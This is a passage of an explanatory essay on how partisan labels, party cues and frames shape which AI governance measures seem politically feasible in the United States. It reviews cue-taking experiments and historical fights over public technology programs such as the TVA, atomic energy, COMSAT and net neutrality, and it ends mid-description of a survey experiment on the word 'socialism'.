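# How partisan labels shape which AI governance options seem politically possible

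## Labels, party cues and the range of AI policy options

The Biden administration promised the chipmaker Intel billions of dollars in subsidies, and the White House (2022) described its "industrial strategy" in a fact sheet on the law behind them. In August 2025 the Trump administration bought about a tenth of the company, largely with subsidies not yet paid out. Condon (2025) reported in *Republicans discover socialism isn't so bad when they do it* that a White House official defended the purchase on grounds of national security, while the Republican senator Rand Paul asked whether it was not "a step toward socialism".

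Arguments of this kind are now common in AI governance, meaning the laws, agencies and public investments that governments use to try to steer artificial intelligence. Many of the proposals are new and technical, and most voters have had little reason to learn the details. Voters might naturally judge a proposal by what other people call it and who supports it, and politicians might expect them to. It is harder than it seems to establish whether voters do this and how much it affects what becomes law, partly because people use the word "labels" for several different things.

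### Label, frame, cue and coding

Suppose a senator proposes a public computing center. The government would buy many AI chips, and universities and small firms could use them at low cost.

A partisan label is a word or name that ties a proposal to a party, leader or ideology. For example, an opponent might call a proposed computing center "socialist computing". This label gives listeners no information about the center's chips, cost or users.

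A supporter who says the center would keep American researchers ahead of China's is using a frame, a way of presenting an issue that stresses one consideration over others. Another supporter might stress jobs, and neither would need to mention a party. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which lists safety, security, job protection and wealth-sharing as the reasons people give for it. Those are four frames for what may be a single policy.

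Next, a newspaper reports that most Democratic senators back the center and most Republicans oppose it. This is a party cue, which is information that a party or leader supports or opposes a proposal. People use such cues as a shortcut to their own view. A cue can be accurate and neutral in tone. If a cue sways busy people, it does so because they trust one side more than the other.

Coding is the process by which people come to see a proposal as belonging to one party or ideology. For example, a state legislator who hears the words "public computing" might take it for a Democratic idea before reading the bill. Labels and cues can both contribute to coding, and so can the fact that only one party sponsors the idea.

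The terms sometimes overlap. "Sanders's plan" is a label because it attaches the name of Senator Bernie Sanders, a self-described democratic socialist, but it is also a cue because listeners can infer that he supports the plan. "Socialist" can act as an indirect cue, because most Americans can guess which party will dislike anything called that. "National security" seems to be purely a frame, but it could become a label if only one party used it. Researchers try to separate the effects of labels, cues and frames with split-sample experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents different wordings of the same question and compare the answers.

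The Trump administration's treatment of state AI laws is a real case of attempted partisan coding. According to the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, the administration has called Colorado's AI law and New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most capable models, "woke" laws from "blue" (Democratic) states. The administration also warns that a "patchwork" of state rules threatens innovation and national security. "Woke" and "blue" are labels, while the patchwork argument is a frame that a Democrat could also use.

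### The measures in dispute

Some AI rules govern a particular use. For example, a state may require a companion chatbot to tell its users that it is not human. Structural interventions go further and change who owns, controls or may build AI. Six kinds come up repeatedly in American debate.

| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Public ownership | Give the government shares in AI companies, or outright control of them |
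| Public computing | Use public money to provide AI chips to researchers, agencies or small firms |
| Licensing or mandatory testing | Bar companies from building or releasing the most capable models without a permit or a passed test |
| Forced sale or breakup | Make a company sell part of its business or split into separate firms |
| Limits on data centers | Pause, cap or set conditions on the buildings that house AI computers |
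| Preemption | Block states, through a federal law or rule, from making or enforcing their own AI rules |

Unlike the other measures, preemption takes power from states and does not itself regulate companies. It belongs in the list because it determines which governments may adopt the others.

Each label also covers a wide range of policies. Public ownership runs from a nonvoting stake of a few percent to full nationalization. Sanders's proposal for a one-time 50% tax on top AI companies, paid in stock into a public fund, falls somewhere between. Testing covers an equally wide range. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require developers of the most capable models to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*), and Illinois legislators have added yearly audits by outside parties.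 These laws impose duties on companies but do not make them wait for a permit. Opponents who call all of this "government control" and supporters who call it "common-sense safeguards" are both choosing which policies the label covers.

### Parties, the Senate and the states

Democrats, broadly on the left, and Republicans, broadly on the right, hold nearly all elected offices in the United States. A federal bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate, and the president can then sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

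Most legislation in the Senate also needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so a minority can block a bill by refusing to let it come to a final vote, a tactic known as the filibuster. Greene (2026) notes in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that a simple majority is enough to approve nominees, pass budget measures or, in effect, override the Senate's own rules. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold 56 seats from January, four short of the threshold, and they disagree about changing it. President Trump can still veto bills, and in an interview quoted in NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), he promised to become "Mr. Veto" and then, at some point, to make deals.

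Unless the Senate changes its rules, an ordinary AI bill in 2027 or 2028 will need the support of some Republican senators, and almost certainly of Trump as well. Partisan labels therefore matter more than a count of seats suggests, because a bill that most voters like and a majority of senators would pass can still fail if a label drives away the last few senators it needs from the other party.

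Presidents can take some measures without a new vote in Congress. The Intel purchase used money that Congress had already provided. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". The order created a task force to challenge such laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. A president can act quickly this way, but a successor can often undo the action just as quickly.

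States have written most of the country's AI law. From January 2027, Democrats will hold 22 state trifectas, meaning the governorship and both legislative chambers, according to *Forget DC. Democrats will dominate state capitals in 2027* (Mathis, 2026). Which party holds a trifecta does not seem to decide whether a state legislates on AI at all. Brennen found that in the first half of 2026, 69% of states with Democratic trifectas and 61% of those with Republican ones had enacted at least one AI law. The national total was 109 laws, plus 28 on data centers. Bill counts are far larger but much less informative, because few bills pass. The Institute for Family Studies cites a late-2025 count in which legislators had enacted only 136 of 1,136 AI-related bills, about 12%.

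### Three tests of political feasibility

Political feasibility is the chance that somebody puts a proposal forward, that a government adopts it and that it stays in place, given who holds power. It makes more sense to test for each of these three than to call a proposal "politically impossible" as though feasibility were one quality, as people often do.

Public support is the easiest part of political feasibility to measure. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of citizens in several countries, asked people to judge hypothetical regulatory proposals that varied in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether public bodies or companies did the governing, and whether the authority was national or international. Respondents strongly supported regulation and in general preferred safety, public governance and international rules. The study also concludes that current policy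 is often out of step with those preferences, so public support should not be treated as a forecast of policy. The proposals did not vary by party or sponsor either, so the answers show what people favor before partisan labels are attached, which usually happens soon after a real proposal appears.

The second test is whether politicians will sponsor a measure and vote for it. In 2025 Republican senators tried to preempt state AI laws by putting a moratorium on them into a budget measure that needed only a simple majority. The Senate rejected the moratorium despite its Republican majority, so the 60-vote rule cannot have been the obstacle. Politicians have moved in the opposite direction on government shareholding. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes such stakes, complained in June that Republican opposition to Trump's purchases had been muted and that some Republicans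 in Congress wanted to write them into law. Cato worried that Democrats would inherit the tool.

That worry concerns the third test, whether a policy lasts after power changes hands. The Intel subsidies passed it only in part, because the funding survived the change of administration but was converted into a government shareholding. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a shareholder lawsuit was seeking to unwind the government's position. One fund manager whose firm owns Intel stock had stopped adding to its holding for that reason. A party can also cut back its own laws while it stays in power. Colorado's Democratic legislature passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and cut it back heavily in 2026, after years of debate. The timing alone cannot show that the label "woke" caused the cutback.

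### The Overton window

The range of acceptable policies is best known as the Overton window. Lehman (2010) recounts in *'The Overton Window'* that the idea was named by colleagues of Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. The center defines the window as "the range of politically realistic policies at a particular time", meaning that politicians can support only what a large section of society regards as legitimate. The term is now popularly used for the tactic of demanding something extreme so that a milder demand looks moderate. Joseph Lehman, the center's president, rejected that reading in an interview for WNYC Studios' *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy* and called the window a model of how ideas and policies change.

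The Overton window is a handy image but hard to measure, because its definition does not specify how large the "large section" must be or whose opinion counts. Observers tend to find the window's edges by watching what politicians dare to propose, so the window cannot then explain why politicians propose it. Few people in 2024 would have placed a Republican president's purchase of a tenth of Intel inside the window. Perhaps the window moved within a year, or perhaps it never constrained a president who could act without a vote. The concept gives no way to choose between these accounts, whereas polls, roll-call votes and a policy's fate under the next government can all be checked.

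### The thesis in four premises

The belief that labels shape which AI policies are possible is really a chain of four premises:

1. Proposals for governing AI acquire partisan labels.
2. Those labels move public opinion.
3. They also move politicians.
4. The set of live options therefore changes.

The first premise is easy to document, at least for prominent proposals. When Sanders proposed the stock tax, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked it as "nationalization", and hours later, Fortune (2026) reported in June, Trump "effectively endorsed the premise anyway". Trump's response fits poorly with the third premise, but one president is a poor sample, and the two plans were different. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes plain that Trump had in mind voluntary stakes, while Sanders wanted a compulsory tax. Reactions to the two plans may therefore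 differ because of the policies as well as the names attached to them.

The second premise is best tested with experiments, since people who dislike a policy are also more likely to repeat an unkind name for it. Surveys without random wording can still be a useful caution. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyzed statistical associations among survey answers and found that support for legal rules depended largely on whether respondents thought current policy was adequate. This suggests that citizens do not simply follow partisan cues. Among people who saw AI mainly as a risk, however, attitudes were more closely tied to ideology and emotion, so labels might have more influence on the very people who most want rules. Because the method measures associations among existing opinions, it cannot show what would happen if a party leader took up the issue.

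Politicians are harder to experiment on, so most of what is known comes from their speeches, sponsorships and votes. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined speeches on AI and work in 33 parliaments. Members of governing parties were somewhat more likely to present AI as an opportunity and call for investment, while opposition parties focused more on threats and leaned toward regulation or restriction. This difference remained after controlling for party family, country and year. It is a correlation, as the paper notes, and does not prove that taking office changes how a party talks. If it does, part of the third premise has cause and effect reversed, because politicians would be choosing frames to suit their position and the frames would have less influence.

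The thesis depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least evidence because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Trump's executive order of December 2025, for example, listed child safety and data center infrastructure among the subjects that federal preemption should leave to the states, and in 2026 state legislators of both parties passed many laws on those subjects. Brennen thinks the order may have steered them there, but also says both topics would probably have drawn plenty of attention without it. If the order did have an effect, the cause could have been the threat of lawsuits and lost broadband money, with the administration's talk of "woke" laws adding little.

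## What experiments show about party cues and frames

Researchers have run perhaps hundreds of split-sample experiments on whether party cues change what people think. Typically, some respondents read a policy along with a party's or its leader's position on it, while others read only the policy. On average, people move toward their preferred party's position and away from the other party's. Researchers disagree much more about how far people move, how long the change lasts and why it happens.

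### Three accounts of why cues work

A Republican voter who has never thought about licensing AI models might hear that most Republican senators oppose it, and then tell a pollster that she opposes it too.

The voter may be taking a shortcut. Studying licensing takes time, and the senators usually share the voter's outlook, so the voter adopts their position instead. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* describes such people as "cognitive misers", who collect only as much information as they think they need. If this explanation is right, party cues should matter most to people who know little about a policy, and less once those people learn what it does or think harder about it.

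Voters may also follow their party out of loyalty. If the party is part of a voter's identity, hearing its position may make them want to agree first and find reasons afterward. Leeper and Slothuus (2014), in *Political parties, motivated reasoning, and public opinion formation*, argue that people with a strong party identity process information in ways that defend that identity. If this is right, the strongest partisans should follow their party most closely, even when it abandons its usual ideology, and should dismiss arguments against its position.

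A voter may instead treat the cue as evidence about the policy. Republican opposition to licensing suggests that it would probably burden companies or enlarge an agency, which is relevant to a voter who dislikes those things. If voters use cues this way, arguments should still influence them alongside the cue, and a surprising endorsement should move them more than a predictable one.

The accounts overlap, because using a cue as a shortcut also relies on the cue being informative. They differ over whether the cue replaces other information, distorts it or adds to it.

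### When the party outweighed the policy

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave 48 liberal and 31 conservative students an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. In one version, the plan paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child and added full medical insurance, food stamps, job training and college tuition. In the other, it paid $250 a month, with partial insurance and a lifetime limit of 18 months. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of Republicans supported the plan, and the other half read the reverse.

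On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals gave the plan an average of 5.46 when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Neither group reliably preferred the plan that fitted its ideology. Yet the students said they based their opinions on the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government, and ranked the views of "the typical Democrat or Republican" as the least important influence.

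Cohen then found that liberal students given no party information preferred the generous plan to the harsh one, 4.75 to 3.31. Liberals who were told that Democrats backed the harsh plan and Republicans the generous one preferred the harsh plan, 5.00 to 3.20. Students who rated themselves knowledgeable about welfare reversed as readily as the rest. Conservatives also reversed in a further study. They said they had read the report as closely as students without party information, and they remembered about as many details. This is hard to explain with the shortcut account, because these students had still read the report.

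Cohen's students, however, were unusual in having both strong party loyalties and strong feelings about welfare, and they read about parties that were almost unanimous. Most of the reports also quoted politicians' arguments, which may explain part of the effect. When Cohen removed the quotations in a small check with 29 liberals, learning that Democrats opposed the generous plan still lowered its rating from 5.20 to 4.07.

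In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) could show respondents either liberal or conservative positions that Donald Trump had actually taken, because he had taken both. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him in either direction. The response of those who knew little about politics fits the shortcut account, while the responses of the other groups fit loyalty. The result concerns one party and one unusually dominant leader, so it may not apply to a senator or a committee chair.

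The same kind of message can work differently once an issue becomes partisan, as happened with trade policy. In 2014, Guisinger showed some of 900 online volunteers an advertisement in which the Republican senator John McCain praised free trade (*Trade Policy is Back in the News*, 2020). Of those who watched it, 36% said trade helped American employment, compared with 30% of the others. Men accounted for the change, and Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in their response.

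By November 2017 Trump had made trade a partisan issue. Guisinger surveyed 1,000 Americans before and after Trump's trip to Asia, and in the second round everyone first read a few lines of Trump praising "new fair trade deals". The share of Republicans who thought trade helped national employment rose from 38% to 68%, while the share of Democrats fell from 31% to 18%. Because everyone read the statement, there was no comparison group, and news coverage of the trip may explain part of the change. A second test in the same survey randomly assigned the wording. Some respondents read that Trump had promised a 45% tariff on Chinese goods but had come home with investment deals instead. Republicans who read this approved of Trump about as much as those who read about less prominent reversals on Japan or South Korea.

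James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested the effect of polarization in 2013, with survey experiments on immigration and oil drilling. Respondents who were told that the parties were far apart relied more on party endorsements and less on the strength of the arguments, and felt more confident in the opinions they formed.

### When arguments still worked

The largest direct test found more room for persuasion than these results seem to leave. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) describe it in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden. Each was asked about 5 of 24 policy issues. For each issue, respondents saw their own leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. A Trump voter might read that harsh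 interrogation rarely produces reliable intelligence, with or without a reminder that Trump had endorsed the practice.

Party leaders' positions changed people's views, often more than the messages did. The messages still worked about as well on people who knew their leader disagreed. Two of the researchers wrote in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* that partisans had treated cues and arguments as "two separate pieces of evidence". Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results, which held up under several further checks.

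This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the loyalty account, in which a cue makes people unresponsive to arguments. It is more compatible with Cohen's findings than it first appears, because a cue can have a larger effect than an argument without eliminating the argument's effect. Someone defending a proposal that the other party's leader has attacked still gains support by arguing for it, but may end up with less than if the leader had said nothing. The conflict with Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus is sharper, because American voters in 2021 hardly needed to be told that the parties were far apart, and arguments still changed their views.

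Surprise also matters, as the evidence account predicts. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst played participants immigration speeches by Barack Obama and Trump, and recordings of an actor saying the same words. Hearing the leader instead of the actor made a difference in one case, when the leader said something unexpected to members of his own party. Cohen had also found, unexpectedly, that students of both ideologies rated a plan more highly when its supporters seemed to be acting out of character.

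*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which policy details reduced the influence of party cues, but encouraging people to think harder did not. These results only partly support the idea that voters use party cues as shortcuts. The details may help voters judge for themselves, but the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) suggests that some voters may instead search them for new signs of what people like them are supposed to think.

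The kind of policy matters as well. The London School of Economics, in LSE (2019), published the researchers' summary of an experiment on American taxes. Democrats would follow their party to either side of a choice between sales and income taxes until they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. Cues had less influence on a policy whose ideological direction was obvious from the start. They also have less influence on people who care about the subject, according to a two-wave survey in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*

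### How large the effects are and how long they last

Cue effects vary widely in size. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, showed American adults Trump's and Obama's positions on five policies and found that opinions shifted by an average of about half a point on a seven-point scale. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* examines cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, a technology that most people know as little about as they do AI licensing. Respondents' support was about 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 when the messenger belonged to their own party rather than the other one. Their trust in the messenger rose more, by over a full point.

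| Experiment | Comparison | Shift | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guisinger | Republicans before and after reading Trump on trade | 1.06 of 4 points | 27% |
| Cohen | Liberals with no cue, or told that Democrats opposed the plan | 1.13 of 6 points | 19% |
| Tappin and Hewitt | No cue, or both leaders' positions | about 0.5 of 6 points | 8% |
| *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* | Messenger from the other party, or from one's own | about 0.4 of 10 points | 4% |

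The comparisons differ, so the percentages give only a rough ranking. Still, the two largest effects come from a small group of committed students and a survey with no untreated group. The broader randomized experiments found smaller effects.

Most experiments measure opinion minutes after the cue. Tappin and Hewitt surveyed their respondents again three days later, and 773 completed both rounds. About half the effect remained, with a wide uncertainty range of 10% to 84%. The effect also lasted among respondents who had not been asked their opinion in the first round, so people were not merely repeating a remembered answer. An earlier experiment that Tappin and Hewitt discuss found a smaller initial effect and none after ten days. The effects of arguments seem to last longer. In research on newspaper opinion pieces, about half of the initial change remained a month later.

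### How frames differ from cues

A frame gives people a reason to support or oppose a policy, while a party cue shows them which side each party is on. A common way to model a frame's effect is to treat an opinion as a weighted average of considerations. Suppose a voter thinks an AI testing law would be good for child safety (+2) and bad for small companies (−2), and weights both equally, for an overall opinion of 0. A speech about child safety that raises its weight to three-quarters lifts the opinion to +1, without changing what the voter believes about the law. If an opponent then talks about small companies and restores equal weights, the opinion returns to 0.

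Competing frames tend to cancel out, at least when people hear both and find them equally convincing. But cues from both parties push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so average opinion may barely move while the gap between the parties grows.

Frames can have little effect even when no one counters them. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some respondents read a single sentence presenting AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box that could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% among respondents who read neither.

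Longer texts shift opinion more. In May 2024 researchers surveyed about 3,000 Americans, some of whom read a mock news article of just over 400 words on AI's benefits or its risks in areas such as jobs, health care and education. A control group read only a short definition of AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, the favorable article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points and the unfavorable one lowered it by 0.67. The unfavorable article also raised how important people considered federal regulation by 0.21, while the favorable article had no detectable effect on this.

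The negative frame was therefore stronger, and hearing both frames might still shift public opinion. The experiment did not test that, since each person read at most one side. Each article also combined many arguments, so it is unclear which of them worked. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They applied no such filter to the control group, so the other two groups may have been left with more attentive readers.

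Frames can also shift policy preferences away from regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies to help people adopt AI-based technology.

### What this predicts for AI

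Few people have settled views on licensing AI models or on public computing, and the names of these policies do not make clear whom they would help. Cues had the strongest effect under these conditions in the tax experiment. A prominent leader who takes a position on such a proposal could probably sway many supporters, especially if the position is unexpected. Opinions on data center limits may be harder to shift, because people who live near a proposed site often have their own reasons to care.

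Timing probably matters too. Guisinger's earlier work with Elizabeth Saunders found that on less partisan issues, even experts from the other party could persuade people. On more partisan issues, the same kind of message failed, and in one case it backfired. Advocates of AI rules who want supporters in both parties would therefore do better to recruit them before the issue becomes more partisan. Some party differences already exist. In the survey reported in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Democrats in the United States and Green Party supporters in Germany were more likely than other parties' supporters to favor all four forms of AI content moderation. This is a correlation, and people may have chosen their party because of values that also lead them to favor moderation.

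Endorsements from famous politicians can also backfire. In the Covid-19 experiments in *Endorsements vs. information*, partisan endorsers often reduced people's intention to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement polarized responses. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often helped and rarely divided people.

All these predictions face a serious objection. People with no view on a new subject may make one up during the interview, using whatever the questionnaire has just mentioned. A large effect on an AI question might then show only that respondents had nothing else to go on, and it could vanish before they next heard about the subject. Tappin and Hewitt's results are somewhat reassuring, since the effects of cues on an obscure question about online sales taxes lasted about as well as those on health care. But they tested only five issues over three days, and none was as new as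 AI.

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated system that surveys American adults about AI every day and publishes the results. These surveys can show whether national opinion is steady, but the average can stay steady while many individuals change their minds in opposite directions. Outside a survey, people hear the same cue repeatedly, so an effect that fades within days may be renewed before it disappears.

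## Socialism as a charge against public technology programs

American politicians called government technology programs socialist long before anyone proposed a public stake in an AI company. The charge is hard to judge because "socialist" has two meanings.

Socialism is an economic system in which society, usually through the state, owns the means of production, such as factories, mines and power plants. A government company that owns dams and sells electricity fits this definition, at least within its own industry, but a rule about how private companies treat their customers does not. When people use the word as a criticism, they usually mean that government is doing too much of something, though what they object to varies by speaker.

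Americans have become less likely to define socialism as government ownership of business. In Gallup polls, 34% gave that definition in 1949 and 17% did in 2018. That year, more people (23%) mentioned equality, and others mentioned social services or people getting along.

YouGov (2026) asked 1,100 adult citizens in August which of 24 things they considered examples of socialism. Respondents most often chose free health care for all (65%) and free college tuition (61%), although a government can pay for either without owning hospitals or universities. Answers about the other items depended heavily on party.

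| Example | Democrats who call it socialism | Republicans who call it socialism |
|---|---|---|
| Public libraries | 47% | 18% |
| Public transportation | 43% | 22% |
| National parks | 40% | 17% |
| Fire departments | 39% | 17% |

Republicans, however, were somewhat more likely than Democrats to call rent control and free college socialist. So Democrats applied the word more readily to established public services, and Republicans to measures that Democrats propose. Some Democrats may have called libraries socialist to argue that socialism cannot be all bad. A voter who hears a public computing center called "socialist" may think of a library or of Venezuela, and the speaker cannot control which.

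### Public power and "creeping socialism"

During the First World War the federal government began building a large hydroelectric dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, and George Norris, a Republican senator from Nebraska, spent the following decade trying to keep it in public hands. President Coolidge blocked one of Norris's bills in 1928. President Hoover vetoed another in 1931, objecting that the government should not compete in business with its own citizens. Franklin Roosevelt signed a broader version in May 1933, which created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that built dams and sold power in seven states. Private utilities challenged the TVA in court and lost.

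Twenty years later, in June 1953, President Eisenhower warned against "creeping socialism". When a reporter asked for an example, he named the TVA. He had a good case by the ordinary definition of socialism, because the federal government owned the TVA's dams, plants and transmission lines.

Eisenhower told his cabinet that he would like to sell the TVA but supposed they could not go that far, so he tried to limit its growth instead. In 1954 he ordered the Dixon-Yates contract, under which two private utility groups would build a new plant to supply the region. The deal collapsed the next year, after a conflict of interest came to light and Memphis decided to build its own plant. In 1959 he signed a law that let the TVA sell bonds to pay for new power stations and in return confined it to roughly the territory it already served.

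The charge of socialism therefore failed against the TVA, but it may have worked better against proposed agencies. Roosevelt and Truman both wanted similar authorities for other river valleys, including the Missouri and the Columbia, and Congress created none of them. The label is only one possible reason. Private utilities lobbied hard against the plans, as did federal dam-building agencies that did not want a rival. The TVA's survival also has an explanation unrelated to rhetoric. Millions of people bought its cheap electricity, and by the mid-1950s about half of its output went to federal defense work, chiefly uranium enrichment.

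Local interest in the TVA has outlasted several changes in the parties' positions. Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, had suggested selling the TVA, and he lost Tennessee. In 2013, the budget of Barack Obama, a Democrat, raised the possibility of a sale, and Republican senator Lamar Alexander of Tennessee objected.

### The atomic energy monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further than the TVA. It gave a new civilian commission ownership of all the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could make it, and it barred ordinary patents on much of the technology. James Newman, a lawyer who had helped Senate staff draft the law, described it in a 1948 book with Byron Miller as "a socialist island" in a private economy. Newman approved of the law and meant the phrase as a description.

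Some House members attacked the bill as socialist, mainly over its patent rules. It passed anyway, less than a year after Hiroshima, when few in Congress wanted private companies to own the ingredients of a bomb. The closest thing to textbook socialism in American technology policy thus became law with support from both parties, which suggests that the label alone does not decide such matters.

Congress ended much of the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954. Eisenhower had asked it to let private companies own and operate reactors under license, and Republicans controlled both chambers. Democrats who favored public power wanted the government to build reactors itself. They called the bill a "giveaway" of technology that taxpayers had paid billions of dollars to develop, and held up the Senate for much of two weeks before losing.

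Private enterprise was a Republican principle, and hostility to public power helped the bill, but so did other changes since 1946. The Soviet Union had tested its own bombs, so the government monopoly no longer protected an American secret. Britain was building a power reactor, and Eisenhower had just promised the United Nations that atomic energy would be used for peaceful purposes. The electrical industry wanted access, and the administration, which was trying to cut spending, was glad to have companies share the cost.

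The market that followed was also less private than either side claimed in its slogans. The commission continued to own the reactor fuel until 1964. Insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage from an accident, so in 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million more from the Treasury. A Democratic plan for the government to build large reactors passed the Senate in 1956 but narrowly failed in the House, where members from coal states had their own reasons to oppose it.

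### Who should own communications satellites

By 1962 the government had paid for rockets that could launch communications satellites, and the telephone company AT&T had built a satellite, Telstar, which went into orbit that July. Congress had to decide who would own the international satellite system. President Kennedy proposed a private corporation regulated by the government, with shares for both the public and the communications companies. Senator Robert Kerr, an Oklahoma Democrat, wanted only the companies to own it. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who had investigated the Dixon-Yates contract, proposed a government authority modeled on the TVA.

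Eisenhower had made the case against Kefauver's option, public ownership, in the last weeks of his presidency, when he described private operation of international communications as the national tradition. State post and telephone offices ran the service in most other countries, so supporters of the bill could present public ownership as foreign without arguing that it would work badly.

Kefauver's allies on the left again used their own label, "giveaway," and warned that AT&T would dominate the new corporation. They filibustered, and on August 14 the Senate voted 63 to 27 to end debate, the first time such a vote had succeeded since 1927. Nearly all Republicans and a small majority of Democrats voted in favor. The Senate then passed the bill 66 to 11, and the House had already approved its own version 354 to 9. The law created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, which sold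 half its shares to communications companies and half to the public. The president appointed three of its directors.

These votes show that public ownership had little support in Congress, but not why. Kennedy wanted a system running before the Soviet Union had one, and AT&T had the engineers, the money and the foreign partners. A senator could prefer a private corporation for those reasons without thinking about socialism. The Senate also never faced a close choice between public and private ownership, because the president had not asked for the public version. If fear of the label had any effect, it was probably earlier, when the administration decided what to propose, so the votes would not show it.

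### Net neutrality and "Obamacare for the Internet"

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking sites, slowing them or charging some for faster delivery. On November 10, 2014, President Obama urged the Federal Communications Commission to protect it by regulating broadband under the legal category that covers telephone companies. The same day, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called net neutrality "Obamacare for the Internet".

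Of the four targets, this one fits the definition of socialism least, because Obama's plan left every cable and wire in private hands. Cruz, who did not use the word "socialism," tied the proposal to a health insurance law that no Republican in Congress had voted for in its final form, and to the name of a president most Republican voters disliked. His phrase was a party cue as much as a label, and people could understand it without knowing telecommunications law.

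Most Republican voters at the time did not share Cruz's view of the underlying practice. In a University of Delaware poll published that week, 81% of respondents opposed letting internet providers charge websites extra for faster delivery. Opposition was 85% among Republicans, slightly higher than among Democrats. The question did not mention net neutrality, Obama or the telephone rules. The poll shows that Republicans favored the goal, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would have backed the plan, because respondents may have disliked both fast lanes and the remedy.

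The commission's three Democrats adopted Obama's approach in February 2015 over the votes of its two Republicans. A Republican majority repealed it in December 2017, also by three to two. That month the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave voters a briefing and arguments from both sides, and 83% then opposed the repeal, including 75% of Republicans. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to restore the rules, with only three Republicans in favor, but the House never took up the measure. A Democratic commission restored the rules in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

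Cruz's phrase did not turn Republican politicians against net neutrality, because Congress had largely split by party on the issue before he used it. The commission's 2010 net neutrality order had also passed on a party-line vote. In 2011 the Republican House voted to overturn that order, and nearly all Senate Republicans supported doing so. The phrase may have helped to keep Republicans in line, or made a position they already held easier to explain. Internet providers were lobbying against the telephone rules throughout, and conservatives had objections to regulating broadband that did not depend on Obama. Republican commissioners also opposed a 2018 plan for a government 5G network, which its backers defended on national security grounds.

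### Testing the label by experiment

Historical cases come with lobbyists, wars and elections attached, which split-sample experiments avoid. The most direct one for "socialism" is by Ozer, Sullivan and Van (2022), who ran two studies for *Viewed from Different Engels?*

Researchers surveyed a census-matched sample of 800 Americans in the summer of 2019. They used each person's ratings of socialism and capitalism to calculate a score from −6 (strongly prefers capitalism) to +6 (strongly prefers socialism). When asked which countries came to mind as socialist, people at the negative end named about 1.3 more adversaries, such as Russia, Cuba or North Korea, than people at the positive end, who named slightly more Nordic countries or the Netherlands. Each side also tended to associate adversaries with the system it liked less. On a scale from −1 (very socialist) to 1 (very capitalist), the predicted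 rating of adversaries was −0.71 among those most hostile to socialism and 0.16 among those most favorable to it.

In the experiment, respondents rated their support for Social Security, welfare and free college on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of them, chosen at random, read that these policies were popular in many socialist countries, and the rest read that they were popular in many capitalist countries. Average support was about 5.3 in the capitalist version and 0.03 points lower in the socialist one. The difference had a margin of error of nearly 0.2 points either way, so the study found no detectable effect and makes a large one unlikely. People who disliked socialism did not react more strongly to the word. But whichever version respondents read, each additional point on the socialism score was associated with about 0.2 points more support for the policies.

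The researchers acknowledged that the comparison was mild. Saying that a policy is popular in socialist countries is a weak attack, and Social Security is one of the most familiar programs in the country.

For the second study they wrote a harsher text, an invented news article that blamed the shortcomings of the Covid-19 stimulus bill on the failures of socialism. They showed it to 530 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Another version was identical except that it replaced "socialism" with "capitalism" throughout.

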